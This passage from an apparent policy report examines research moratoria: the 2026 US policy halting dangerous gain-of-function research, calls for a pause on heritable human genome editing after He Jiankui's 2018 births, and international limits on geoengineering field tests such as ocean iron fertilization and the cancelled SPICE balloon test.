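The 2014 pause had also stopped work that the government later decided should continue, but it named three groups of viruses. The 2025 wording was broader, so officials and universities had to guess what it covered, and the threat of losing their funding gave them good reason to be cautious.

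### The policy of July 2026

The executive order gave OSTP 120 days to produce the new policy, and OSTP took 441. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal money for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful (which includes creating mirror-image organisms);
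2. disrupting immunity or a vaccine's effectiveness against it;
3. making it resist useful drugs or other measures, or evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent.

The ban is not limited to a list of pathogens, but it applies only if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious losses to farming.

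A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of these outcomes. It can still be funded after review. The researcher must first declare in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it might, the researcher and an institutional review entity of at least five experts analyse the risks and benefits, and later write a plan for keeping the work out of the prohibited category. A single federal board then has about 90 days to advise the funding agency, or 30 in an emergency or when the case is critical to national security. If approved work unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the researcher must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.

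Violators can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance a material condition of payment under the law on false claims against the government, which exposes institutions to lawsuits for false declarations. The board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say their work is not covered. These audits could be the most useful change if the board has the staff to do them, because P3CO had no comparable check on proposals that nobody referred.

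In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya calls the policy a "paradigm shift" and the first explicit prohibition of its kind. He also wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer assess their own work, 虎嗅网 reports. The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, presents the policy in its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones, and as a way to restore public trust.

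Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, doubts that the standard is clear. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), he says the ways officials could apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". A project is banned if it poses a "substantial risk" of a forbidden outcome, but goes to the board if it has only the potential for one. A footnote adds that officials should weigh the possible benefits for medical countermeasures, but does not specify how much benefit would outweigh how much harm.

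Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, is harsher. She told the same reporter that she thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. In 虎嗅网, she points out that scientists often do experiments because they can't predict the results. The American Society for Microbiology argues that the banned categories are broad enough to weaken the response to future outbreaks. The society's strategy chief, Allen Segal, says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that he welcomes the pressure on other countries to meet American standards but would rather the government spent money on safer facilities and training.

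Bhattacharya's point about homework is only partly right. The board is separate from any one agency, and the government must publish its members' names, which addresses a complaint about P3CO. But the funding agencies create the board jointly, some of its members are officials, and each agency still makes its own final decision. Researchers and their employers also do most of the initial sorting. In January 2025, Snyder, Epstein and colleagues had argued for a separate authority in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership*, and two bills introduced that March would have created an independent board by law.

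### Deadlines and projects still on hold

CIDRAP reported that the policy would start in mid-November. The policy gave the agencies 90 days to set up the board and 120 days to issue guidance to institutions, which put the deadlines in mid-October and mid-November, or about a week later if counted from the public release on 28 July. Institutions have until January 2027 to set up their review entities and appoint a contact officer.

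In late November, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy among future changes in its bulletin and told researchers to keep watching for guidance. The bulletin included other NIH notices issued as late as 16 November, but none that put this policy into effect. There was also no public sign of the board's membership.

The delay prolongs the pause because the suspension ends only when agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Until then, even a project that the board would readily approve has to wait. Such a condition gives the government a reason to write rules, but researchers bear nearly all the burden when the government is slow.

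In a related case, NIH ended a network for studying emerging diseases in 2025, calling it unsafe, but Congress made NIH restore it for at least a year. According to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026), the revived network is barred from searching for new viruses in wildlife, which researchers say defeats much of its purpose.

### Effects on research

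Vakili and colleagues measured how funding limits affected stem cell research, but nobody seems to have done the same for these pauses and virology. We know how many projects were halted, but not what they would have found or how many scientists changed subject.

Even the value of the research in general is hard to establish. GAO searched for literature from 2019 to 2024 on its risks and benefits and found only 11 relevant journal sources, seven of them commentaries. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, although one of the seven considered the advances incremental. The sources differed on whether it had led to vaccines or treatments. Estimates of how many lives would be lost or saved because of a pause are therefore mostly guesswork.

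### Outside the United States

The 2012 pause was international, but the later two reached other countries mainly through American grants. No other major funder appears to have matched the 2014 pause.

The Dutch government instead used export law, telling Fouchier he needed a licence to send his 2011 findings abroad for publication. He applied under protest and received one. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether the licence was required. Germany's national ethics council recommended a law on dual-use research in 2014, but the government did not enact one. The country's main research organisations set up a joint committee and encouraged institutions to form local ones.

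Canada requires a licence for most work with human pathogens, whoever pays for it, so it already had the authority over private laboratories that the United States still lacks. China passed a biosecurity law in 2020 that restricts high-risk biotechnology. WHO published a framework for governing risky life-science research in 2022, but it is not binding.

The new American policy calls for an end to dangerous gain-of-function research worldwide and bars federal money for any life-science research in countries of concern. The funding ban keeps the United States from funding research that could cause an accident in those countries, but it also removes a way to influence laboratories there or find out what they do, as withholding federal money did with in vitro fertilization research.

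### Whether oversight accumulated

The strongest evidence that capacity lasted is the wording of the rules. The seven outcomes banned in 2026 are almost the same as the seven kinds of experiment that triggered extra review under the government's 2012 policy on dual-use research, which covered 15 agents and toxins. Those seven kinds were derived from a 2004 National Academies report. Institutional review entities also survived the collapse of the 2024 policy and kept their name, and the bar on countries of concern grew out of a narrower one. Some of the work universities did to prepare for the 2024 rules was probably still useful.

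Some people also carried experience from one round to the next. Gerald Parker, who co-wrote the proposal for an independent authority, had chaired the NSABB when it recommended broader rules in 2023. He went to work on biosecurity at the White House in 2025 but left that summer. Officials also corrected some earlier faults. The 2017 framework covered more pathogens than the 2014 pause, and the 2026 policy requires the board to publish its members' names and an annual account of its recommendations.

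The case against lasting capacity is that these pieces never became a system people could rely on. Each round of policy introduced a new central term, from "gain-of-function research of concern" to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" to "dangerous gain-of-function research", and changed which research was covered. The 2026 policy replaces those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Scientists had to learn a new definition each time, and following the rules did not protect them from another halt.

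Later pauses were easier to impose, but that is poor evidence of greater capacity for coordinated restraint, because a president can stop federal grants by order whether or not anyone has paused before. Later pauses were also harder to end than the 2012 one, and they depended less and less on agreement. In 2012 influenza researchers chose to pause their own work. In 2014 the government combined a funding ban with a request for voluntary cooperation and a long public consultation. In 2025 it began by ordering a suspension under threat of penalties.

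The earlier pauses may not have caused this decline in trust, since the COVID-19 dispute would probably have led to some new restriction even if nobody had paused in 2012 or 2014. But P3CO reviews, the main product of the 2014 pause, were too secret and too rare to reassure the people who later demanded a ban. If the review committee had published its reasons and reviewed more projects, the government might have had a system to strengthen in 2025.

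### The five questions

The substance of many rules lasted, but the oversight bodies proved less durable. The HHS committee that reviewed projects under P3CO has lost its role, and its successor has yet to show publicly that it is working. The list of worrying outcomes and the duty of institutions to look for them have lasted best.

Outsiders could seldom detect a breach because reviews under P3CO were confidential. Even NIH and EcoHealth disagreed about whether EcoHealth had reported a result. The audits planned for 2026 would make breaches easier to detect in federally funded work. Institutions that receive federal money must also report relevant work funded by others, but institutions that receive none are only encouraged to follow the rules. According to the policy, stopping private research altogether would take a new law.

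The government responded severely to the violations it alleged in the EcoHealth case, but only about three years after NIH first accused the organisation. That is too slow to stop a dangerous experiment, though it may deter others from failing to submit a report.

Nobody has tracked trust through all three pauses, but it seems to have fallen. The influenza researchers kept their promise in 2012, which gave them some reason to trust each other. Since then, advocates of control have complained of secrecy, and many virologists now see the rules as hostile to their field. Gronvall, in 虎嗅网, accuses the administration of treating scientists, rather than disease, as the enemy.

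Officials have repeatedly used parts of the old rules for new pathogens, beginning with H7N9 in 2013. The 2026 policy also covers threats to crops and livestock. It mostly doesn't restrict purely computational work. OSTP will convene a group to monitor developments that combine biology and artificial intelligence, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), but the group has no power to stop them.

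## Heritable human genome editing: calls for a moratorium before and after the first births

Scientists have repeatedly called for a moratorium on heritable genome editing, but no government or international body has declared a worldwide one. Most researchers held back because they shared an understanding that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A researcher in China violated that understanding in 2018. No one defied the 1974 pause or the 2012 pause on bird flu research as openly, so this case better shows what happens to restraint after a breach.

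### The calls of 2015

In 2012 biologists adapted a bacterial defence system into a gene-editing tool, CRISPR, which made it cheap and fairly simple to change DNA in living cells. By early 2015 researchers had edited mouse and monkey embryos, and many people expected papers on human embryos soon.

In March, Lanphier, Urnov and colleagues asked scientists in *Nature* to agree not to modify the DNA of human reproductive cells, even in laboratory research. All of them worked instead on somatic editing, which treats other cells of the body, so patients do not pass the changes on. They argued that editing embryos could have unpredictable effects on later generations, and they feared that a public outcry would hold back their own therapies. Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu replied in *Germ-line editing* that in vitro fertilization (IVF) had also had unpredictable effects on future generations when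 doctors introduced it.

Another group, which included Asilomar organisers David Baltimore and Paul Berg, had met in Napa, California, that January. It wanted scientists to discourage any attempt at a pregnancy, even where the law might allow one, while laboratory research continued and a larger international meeting considered the matter. *Moral reasons to edit the human genome* reports that, in the same year, the International Society for Stem Cell Research called for a moratorium on clinical use but supported laboratory work, and NIH refused to fund any gene editing in embryos.

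The narrower position prevailed. In April a team in Guangzhou published the first genome-editing experiments on human embryos, using embryos that could not develop into babies. Researchers could therefore keep learning about the risks during the years of restraint, a combination that the Collingridge dilemma suggests is hard to arrange. But each laboratory advance made a pregnancy with an edited embryo easier to attempt.

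### Why the summit's conditions were not a moratorium

In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington, modelled on Asilomar. Its twelve organisers published a statement, *On Human Gene Editing*, which Issues in Science and Technology reprinted. They wrote that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with any clinical use of heritable editing until researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They also wanted regular reviews of the question and a permanent international forum.

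The statement never mentions a moratorium. Some writers think its end conditions are enough to make it one, but it doesn't specify who would decide whether they have been met, whose consensus would count, or how to measure that consensus. The organisers spoke for themselves, committed no funder or government, and acknowledged that each nation had the authority to regulate its own scientists. They did not say what should happen to anyone who went ahead.

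Expert opinion soon shifted. In 2017 the US National Academies suggested that heritable editing might one day be allowed for certain serious diseases. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* notes that they called for neither immediate use nor a moratorium. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* reports that the German Ethics Council observed a wider change among experts, who had gone from treating heritable editing as impermissible while its risks were unknown to treating it as permissible once they were accurately known. This change could encourage a researcher who wanted to go ahead, especially one who trusted his own assessment of the risks.

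### The births of 2018

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV need to enter cells. The embryos had no disease to correct, and fertility clinics could already protect such children from infection by washing the father's sperm.

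In late November 2018, just before a second international summit opened in Hong Kong, a journalist found the project in China's clinical trial registry. He Jiankui then announced in online videos that twin girls had been born. The same week, he published his own ethical principles for such work.

Several American scientists had known at least part of the plan. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford geneticist on the committee organising the Hong Kong summit, heard in February that He Jiankui intended to start pregnancies and told him not to. Stephen Quake, He Jiankui's former adviser at Stanford, urged him to get proper ethical approval. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He Jiankui's company, learned of the pregnancy by email in April and wrote back that he disapproved, but stayed on as an adviser. None of them raised concerns publicly. Stanford later investigated its staff and found no misconduct.

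Insiders could see the breach months before the births, but nobody was responsible for receiving a warning. Those who heard of the plan had been told in confidence, and some assumed that their advice would be enough. They could also believe He Jiankui's claim that a hospital ethics committee had approved the work. A Chinese court later found that his team had forged the approval. In the repeated-game calculation, a breach has consequences if a rival notices it, but here the people who noticed had no agreed way to respond.

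Chinese law was little help either, because a 2003 government guideline forbade implanting genetically manipulated embryos but carried no criminal penalty. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* groups China with India, Ireland and Japan as countries that banned the practice through guidelines, which are harder to enforce than laws.

### How scientists, courts and lawmakers responded

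More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within a day, and his university dismissed He Jiankui in January 2019. That December, a court in Shenzhen convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000 at the time. Scientific American reports that the court also revealed the birth of a third edited baby.

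China then amended its criminal code to make it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo when the circumstances are serious, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. The amendment took effect in March 2021, and prosecutors no longer need to rely on a general law about unlicensed doctors.

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit were more ambivalent. In a statement published by the National Academies, they called the procedure irresponsible and criticised its weak medical purpose, poor design and secrecy. Yet they also declared that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. They replaced the first summit's requirement of broad societal consensus with only "attention to societal effects", along with oversight, medical need, a lack of alternatives and long-term follow-up. They may well have had good scientific reasons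 for relaxing the standard, since editing had become more precise, but doing so in the same statement in which they condemned the defector weakened the message.

### The call of 2019 and the objections to it

In March 2019 Eric Lander, the director of the Broad Institute, and 17 colleagues from seven countries called for an actual moratorium. They wanted nations to commit voluntarily not to approve any clinical use of heritable editing unless certain conditions were met. Nations would first approve no uses for a fixed period, and the group thought five years "might be appropriate", MIT Technology Review reports. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice, consulted internationally for perhaps two years, and established that its own society broadly agreed. The group wrote of proceeding "with due respect to the opinions of humankind", according to *Experts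 call for gene edit ban*.

This plan filled most of the gaps in the 2015 statement by naming governments as the parties, setting the length of the pause and describing how it would end. Lander, Berg and two other organisers of the 2015 summit signed it. Francis Collins of NIH told Time that he wanted no more "rogue eruptions" of experiments while safety questions remained open.

Baltimore and Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, did not sign. Doudna said she preferred strict regulation to a moratorium, which she thought would be indefinite and offer no route to responsible use. Her first objection is weak, since the plan had a fixed initial period. The second reflects a real disagreement over whether experts should write standards for a first trial before anyone has decided that there should be one. Writing them early prepares regulators, but it can also make the trial seem inevitable.

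Other critics doubted that a voluntary pause would stop the next He Jiankui. It probably would not stop someone working in secret, but it might stop someone who needs a licence. In June 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said that he planned to implant edited embryos. Russia's health ministry replied in October that this would be premature and cited WHO's position, which had given officials a reason to refuse.

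No group of governments adopted Lander's framework.

### WHO and the international commission

WHO had set up an expert committee in December 2018. Within months the committee advised that clinical use of heritable editing was "irresponsible at this time", and WHO accepted the advice, according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Joins Consensus Against Germline Gene Editing*. In July 2019 WHO's director-general asked regulators everywhere not to allow further clinical work until they had properly considered its implications. This was the closest anyone came to a global moratorium, though countries were free to ignore it.

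The committee also had WHO start a registry of human genome editing trials, covering both somatic and heritable work. Registration depends on researchers coming forward or on their national registries passing on the information. Such entries can still be useful. He Jiankui registered his trial belatedly, and the entry helped expose him. The committee's final reports in 2021 also recommended a confidential way to report suspect research, which Porteus or Mello might have used had it existed earlier.

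Meanwhile the American academies and the Royal Society had convened an international commission to work out the pathway that the Hong Kong organisers wanted. Its September 2020 report said that nobody should attempt a pregnancy until researchers could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. If a country then chose to proceed, it should limit the first uses to serious single-gene diseases, in couples with little or no chance of having an unaffected child otherwise. In *Reactions to the National Academies/Royal Society Report on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, Sherkow, Soni and colleagues collected the views of some three dozen experts, who disagreed with parts of the report and pointed out omissions.

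A third summit, in London in March 2023, concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". The experts had by then been making much the same judgement for more than seven years, but their views on what would justify reversing it had changed.

### What national laws prohibit

The most thorough survey of national rules came out a month after the commission's report. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, examined 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96.

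| Policy in the 96 countries | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Editing embryos in the laboratory only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited outright | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited with exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear or not addressed | 21 | 62 |

Darnovsky argued that "a global agreement could be within reach" in a statement from the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that wants such bans and employed two of the survey's four authors. The figures show much wider agreement than the debate among scientists suggests. But they are weak evidence of how strong the rules are, because the survey counted guidelines and codes as well as legislation, and a prohibition can be just a guideline, as China's was in 2003.

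These prohibitions are even weaker evidence that the calls for a moratorium achieved anything, because many of them are older than CRISPR. A European treaty of 1997, the Oviedo Convention, already forbade its parties to alter the genome of a person's descendants, and legislators in several countries had written bans while worried about cloning. He Jiankui's experiment led directly to a new law in China. Elsewhere, most of the legal barriers would exist even if the summits had never been held.

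### The American rider

The United States has no statute that makes heritable editing a crime. Instead, since December 2015, Congress has attached a condition, or rider, to the annual law that funds the FDA. Anyone who wants to test a new treatment on people must submit an application to the FDA, and the trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives it unless the agency objects. The rider forbids the FDA to spend money on acknowledging an application that involves an embryo with a heritable modification, and requires the agency to treat any such application as not received, so the 30 days never start and nobody can lawfully begin a trial.

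Congress must renew the rider with each year's funding, and has kept doing so. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill, but the full committee restored it a few weeks later. Like the earlier limits on fetal research, the rider is a pause with an end date that never takes effect. To end it, a legislator would only have to leave a paragraph out of a very long bill. The FDA would still have to judge any application on its merits, but with little preparation, because the rider has kept it from reviewing any.

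The rider also leaves large gaps. As the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen explained in an article republished by Jewish World Review, the FDA cannot accept applications to edit reproductive cells or embryos, but privately funded laboratories may edit them as long as nobody starts a pregnancy. The federal government does not fund research on human embryos, so private companies seeking a product have become important funders.

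### Companies and a ten-year call

In May 2025 three organisations representing companies and scientists in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium. According to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), they wanted stronger national and international bans, no academic or financial rewards for researchers who do unsanctioned work, and limits on access to the necessary equipment and materials. Earlier calls were less detailed about enforcement. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that the declaration has no legal force. The moratorium also serves the signatories' interests, since the alliance, to which some of Lanphier's co-signatories belonged in 2015, represents firms that sell somatic therapies. The pause would barely affect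 these firms, but a scandal could do them serious harm.

Within months, several start-ups were pursuing the opposite goal:

- **Manhattan Genomics** of New York and **Bootstrap Bio** of California both planned to edit embryos to prevent serious disease. Both had closed by early 2026 because of money problems and internal conflict, according to a WIRED article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society.
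- **Origin Genomics** is a new company from Cathy Tie, who founded Manhattan Genomics. Its launch announcement in March 2026 promised to work only in the United States and under independent ethical review. Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to some unapproved treatments, as a way round the federal prohibition, *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports.
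- **Preventive**, founded by Lucas Harrington, a former student of Doudna's, has raised almost $30 million. KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among its reported backers. According to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*, the company has reportedly looked to the United Arab Emirates, where the rules are looser.

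The therapy organisations repeated their call that November, and ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) cited commercial efforts to normalise the practice. In August 2026, Smith and Hunt made the case again in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026). In October, two bioethicists writing in the medical journal *JAMA* asked for enforceable international rules, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

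The technique has since improved. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, which avoids some of the damage that CRISPR can cause. In June 2026, Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University reported using it on two genes in human embryos with relatively high efficiency. The Center for Genetics and Society notes that the researchers said clinical use "remains premature". Zimmer (2026) wrote in *The New York Times* that Nucleus Genomics, a private company, would support the next stage, including a search for ways to avoid mosaic embryos, in which only some cells carry the edit.

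The difficulty of checking an edited embryo is still a serious obstacle. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) explains that clinics can test a few cells from an embryo but cannot check them all without destroying it. The only publicly known births from edited embryos are the three from He Jiankui's experiment.

### A stronger norm, or one that nobody has tested

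No further births have become known in eight years, which looks like successful restraint. One explanation is that the response to He Jiankui strengthened the norm. Other scientists watched him lose his job and go to prison, China added a specific crime to its criminal code, and Russia refused Rebrikov. Even the start-ups acknowledge the norm to some extent, promising ethical oversight and presenting safety as a condition for going ahead. Finnemore and Sikkink would see such justifications as evidence that a standard exists.

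The other explanation is that hardly anyone has had a good reason to break it. Most couples at risk of passing on a single-gene disease can use IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. If both parents are carriers of cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a 75% chance of not having the disease. Editing would help only in the rare cases where every embryo would inherit a disorder. Given this limited need and the technical problems, few clinics could offer a product worth the legal risk. The two start-ups that closed appear to have run out of money and lost the goodwill of their staff, and no one had to take enforcement action against them.

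Three-person IVF, a related technique that combines the parents' DNA with a donor's healthy mitochondria, suggests what could happen if demand for heritable editing grew. The American rider blocks it too. But the Center for Genetics and Society reported in November 2026 that a recent investigation by the news site STAT had found clinics in countries without regulation routinely offering it to foreign patients. Doctors have promoted it well beyond the mitochondrial diseases it was meant for, without evidence that it works. The comparison is imperfect because many people find swapping mitochondria less troubling than rewriting genes, but it shows patients and clinics moving to wherever the rules are weakest once a technique is good enough to sell.

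The second explanation fits more of the evidence. Punishment has probably deterred scientists who need a university post or a licence, but it has not deterred investors. Lack of interest does not easily explain Rebrikov's case, and He Jiankui's experiment shows that an immature technique and a lack of medical need won't stop everyone, so low demand cannot be the only explanation. The norm seems to hold where a regulator must approve the work, but it has not yet been tested with a reliable technique, a paying customer and a permissive country all at once.

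### The five questions

The rules on heritable editing have lasted longer than the expert bodies. The Chinese law, the older national bans and the American rider are all still in place, whereas the WHO committee and the international commission finished their reports and disbanded. In 2018 the summit organisers had to repeat their predecessors' 2015 request for a permanent forum. Some rules are still changing. South Africa's research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew it in 2025 after critics asked for wider consultation. Wits University reports that a national meeting in October 2026 reached no decision, and that no country's law explicitly permits heritable editing.

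A breach of a moratorium would be hard to detect, because an edited embryo looks like any other and a private clinic has no need to publish. The world learned of the twins because He Jiankui wanted recognition, and of the third child because a court mentioned it. Someone who edited embryos only for the money could go undetected for much longer.

The Chinese authorities punished the breach more severely than any government or funder had punished one involving recombinant DNA, but they took a year to do it and used a law written for another purpose. The punishment did not end He Jiankui's career. He returned to research after his release in 2022, and in June 2025 he announced plans for a new embryo-editing laboratory in Austin, Texas, according to Jewish World Review. Krishanu Saha, a bioengineer, told Scientific American that some people think the births show the procedure is safe because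 nobody has reported problems in the twins. No independent team has published an examination of the children, so there is no good evidence either way.

Trust is hard to judge because nobody measured it. The scientists who kept to the norm learned that colleagues would hear of a breach and keep quiet, which is unlikely to have increased their trust. Since then, leading figures in the field have split over whether to have a moratorium, although nearly all oppose clinical use for now.

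There is little sign that anyone has used this machinery for a different risk. The Global Observatory for Genome Editing, a network that Sheila Jasanoff helped to found, ended its May 2025 summit by proposing a charter on emerging technologies and human dignity, which would cover much more than genetics (Spiked Media, *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025*, 2025). No government has taken up the proposal.

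## Geoengineering: limits on field tests before any deployment

Governments began restricting geoengineering in 2008. Most of the field tests affected have been too small to do direct harm, but opponents usually object to where the research might lead, and a safety assessment of a single experiment cannot address that concern.

Different rules apply to adding iron to the ocean and to reflecting sunlight. Iron makes plankton grow in parts of the ocean that lack it, and some of the carbon they absorb may sink when they die. Pouring iron from a ship resembles dumping waste, so countries could regulate it under an existing treaty system. No treaty deals specifically with reflecting sunlight, whether by spraying particles into the stratosphere or by brightening clouds with sea salt. The main global text is a 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), the UN's principal treaty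 on nature.

### Iron in the ocean

Between 1993 and 2007, scientists ran about a dozen iron fertilization experiments without much public argument. In 2007 an American company, Planktos, planned to spread iron near the Galápagos Islands and sell carbon credits. It ran out of money before it could do so, but governments had noticed the plan. In May 2008 the parties to the CBD asked each other to ensure that no ocean fertilization took place until it had an adequate scientific basis and a global control system. They exempted small scientific studies in coastal waters. According to ETC Group (2024), an organisation that campaigns against geoengineering, the exemption did not extend to studies used for "generating and selling carbon offsets".

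That October, the parties to the two treaties on ocean dumping, the London Convention of 1972 and the stricter London Protocol of 1996, decided that they should allow ocean fertilization only for legitimate scientific research. *Marine geoengineering*, published by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency that hosts both treaties, describes their decisions. The London exemption didn't limit research to coastal waters, so within five months governments had adopted two different rules for the same experiments.

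In January 2009 the research ship *Polarstern* left Cape Town for the Southern Ocean with about 20 tonnes of iron sulphate for an Indo-German experiment called LOHAFEX. ETC Group protested that an experiment in the open ocean broke the CBD decision, and Germany's environment ministry asked the research ministry to stop it. The research ministry made the scientists wait while outside experts reviewed the environmental and legal questions, then let them go ahead later that month. They fertilized about 300 square kilometres of ocean. Small crustaceans ate much of the resulting algal bloom, and little extra carbon sank.

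The German government had to improvise its review with a ship already at sea, because the London parties had not yet written a procedure. They adopted one in 2010. Under it, a government first checks that a project is real science, meaning that it addresses a scientific question, has passed peer review, will lead to published results and will not directly make money for its organisers. If the project meets these criteria, the government assesses the risks to the sea.

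### Haida Gwaii and the unfinished amendment

In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, owned by the village of Old Massett in British Columbia, put more than 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific west of the Haida Gwaii islands. It hoped to feed salmon and sell carbon credits. Russ George, who had run Planktos, directed the work. The plan to sell credits would probably have disqualified the project under the 2010 procedure, but nobody applied it. The project first became public through press reports in October. The company said that Canadian officials had known of the plan beforehand. Investigators searched its offices the following March but never announced any charges.

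The London parties responded by trying to make their rules binding. On 18 October 2013 they adopted an amendment, which appears in the Centre for International Law's *2013 Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* (2013). It would let a state permit ocean fertilization only as legitimate research, and the permit would oblige the operator to monitor the site and report on it. The parties could later add other techniques to the amendment's list.

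The amendment is not in force. Two-thirds of the protocol's more than 50 parties, or at least 34, must accept it, and it will then bind only those that have. IMO recorded the first acceptance, from the United Kingdom, in 2016, and by 2025 there were nine. At the rate since 2013, the amendment would not reach the threshold before the 2050s. IMO announced that the parties drew up a work plan in 2025 to win more ratifications. IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* notes that delegates were again reminded of the importance of acceptances.

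Some governments can assess ocean tests without the amendment. In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) permitted scientists from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution to release about 65,000 litres of sodium hydroxide in the Gulf of Maine, to test whether more alkaline seawater absorbs more carbon dioxide. The agency issued the permit under a 1972 ocean dumping law, and could probably have done so even if nobody had ever restricted ocean fertilization.

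### The wording of the 2010 decision

At their October 2010 meeting in Nagoya, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) extended their caution to all kinds of geoengineering. The CBD's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* reproduces the passage, paragraph 8(w) of decision X/33.

| Element | Wording | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | "Invites Parties and other Governments, according to national circumstances and priorities", to consider guidance | Governments may decline |
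| Activity | "no climate-related geo-engineering activities that may affect biodiversity take place" | Tests too small to affect wildlife fall outside |
| End condition | "an adequate scientific basis on which to justify such activities", and proper consideration of the risks | Nobody has the job of deciding when this is met |
| Exemption | "small scale scientific research studies that would be conducted in a controlled setting" | Researchers must need specific data and assess the environmental impact first |

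The paragraph applies while there is no global system of control. A footnote defines geoengineering broadly, as any technology that deliberately reduces sunlight or increases carbon uptake on a large scale and may affect biodiversity. The definition excludes capturing carbon dioxide from fossil fuels before it is released.

Campaigners call this a "de facto moratorium". The HOME Alliance (2026), a coalition against geoengineering, used the phrase in a briefing for November's climate conference. Many lawyers dislike it. Decisions by the CBD's parties are generally not binding, and in this one the parties only invited each other to consider guidance. The United States never joined the convention. It is also unclear whether a "controlled setting" has to be a laboratory or could be an area of open sky monitored with instruments.

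Even specialists describe the decision very differently. Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2019), calls it a moratorium and thinks it obliges states to control privately funded research too, but adds that the smallest experiments usually fall outside it. Hassan (2024), in *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, writes only that it "discourages" large-scale geoengineering. The Japanese researchers Sugiyama and Sugiyama argued that the delegates were poorly informed and negotiated in haste, which ETC Group disputed.

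"Moratorium" fairly describes the decision's effect on large-scale use, as long as it isn't taken to mean a legal prohibition. The term is misleading for research, because the parties included a way for small studies to proceed in the same sentence.

The parties reaffirmed the moratorium in 2012 and 2016, and at Cali in 2024 they urged each other to implement it. ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024) describes this as going further than the original text. The parties met again in Yerevan in October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) includes synthetic biology and invasive species in its list of scientific topics, but not geoengineering. A week after the meeting, the HOME Alliance was still asking governments to uphold the moratorium.

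### Two cancelled experiments

British researchers planned the first well-known outdoor test of equipment for reflecting sunlight. Their project, SPICE, was to fly a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk in October 2011 and pump up to 150 litres of water through a hose. The engineers wanted to learn how a long hose behaves in the wind, and the water would have had no effect on the climate.

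The research council that paid for SPICE had made the test conditional on a "stage gate", a review by an independent panel. The panel was satisfied about safety and legal compliance but wanted the team to do more to understand the public's views and think through how others might use the results. The council postponed the test in September 2011. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled the test, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that two people involved had filed without the rest of the team knowing. The laboratory and modelling work continued.

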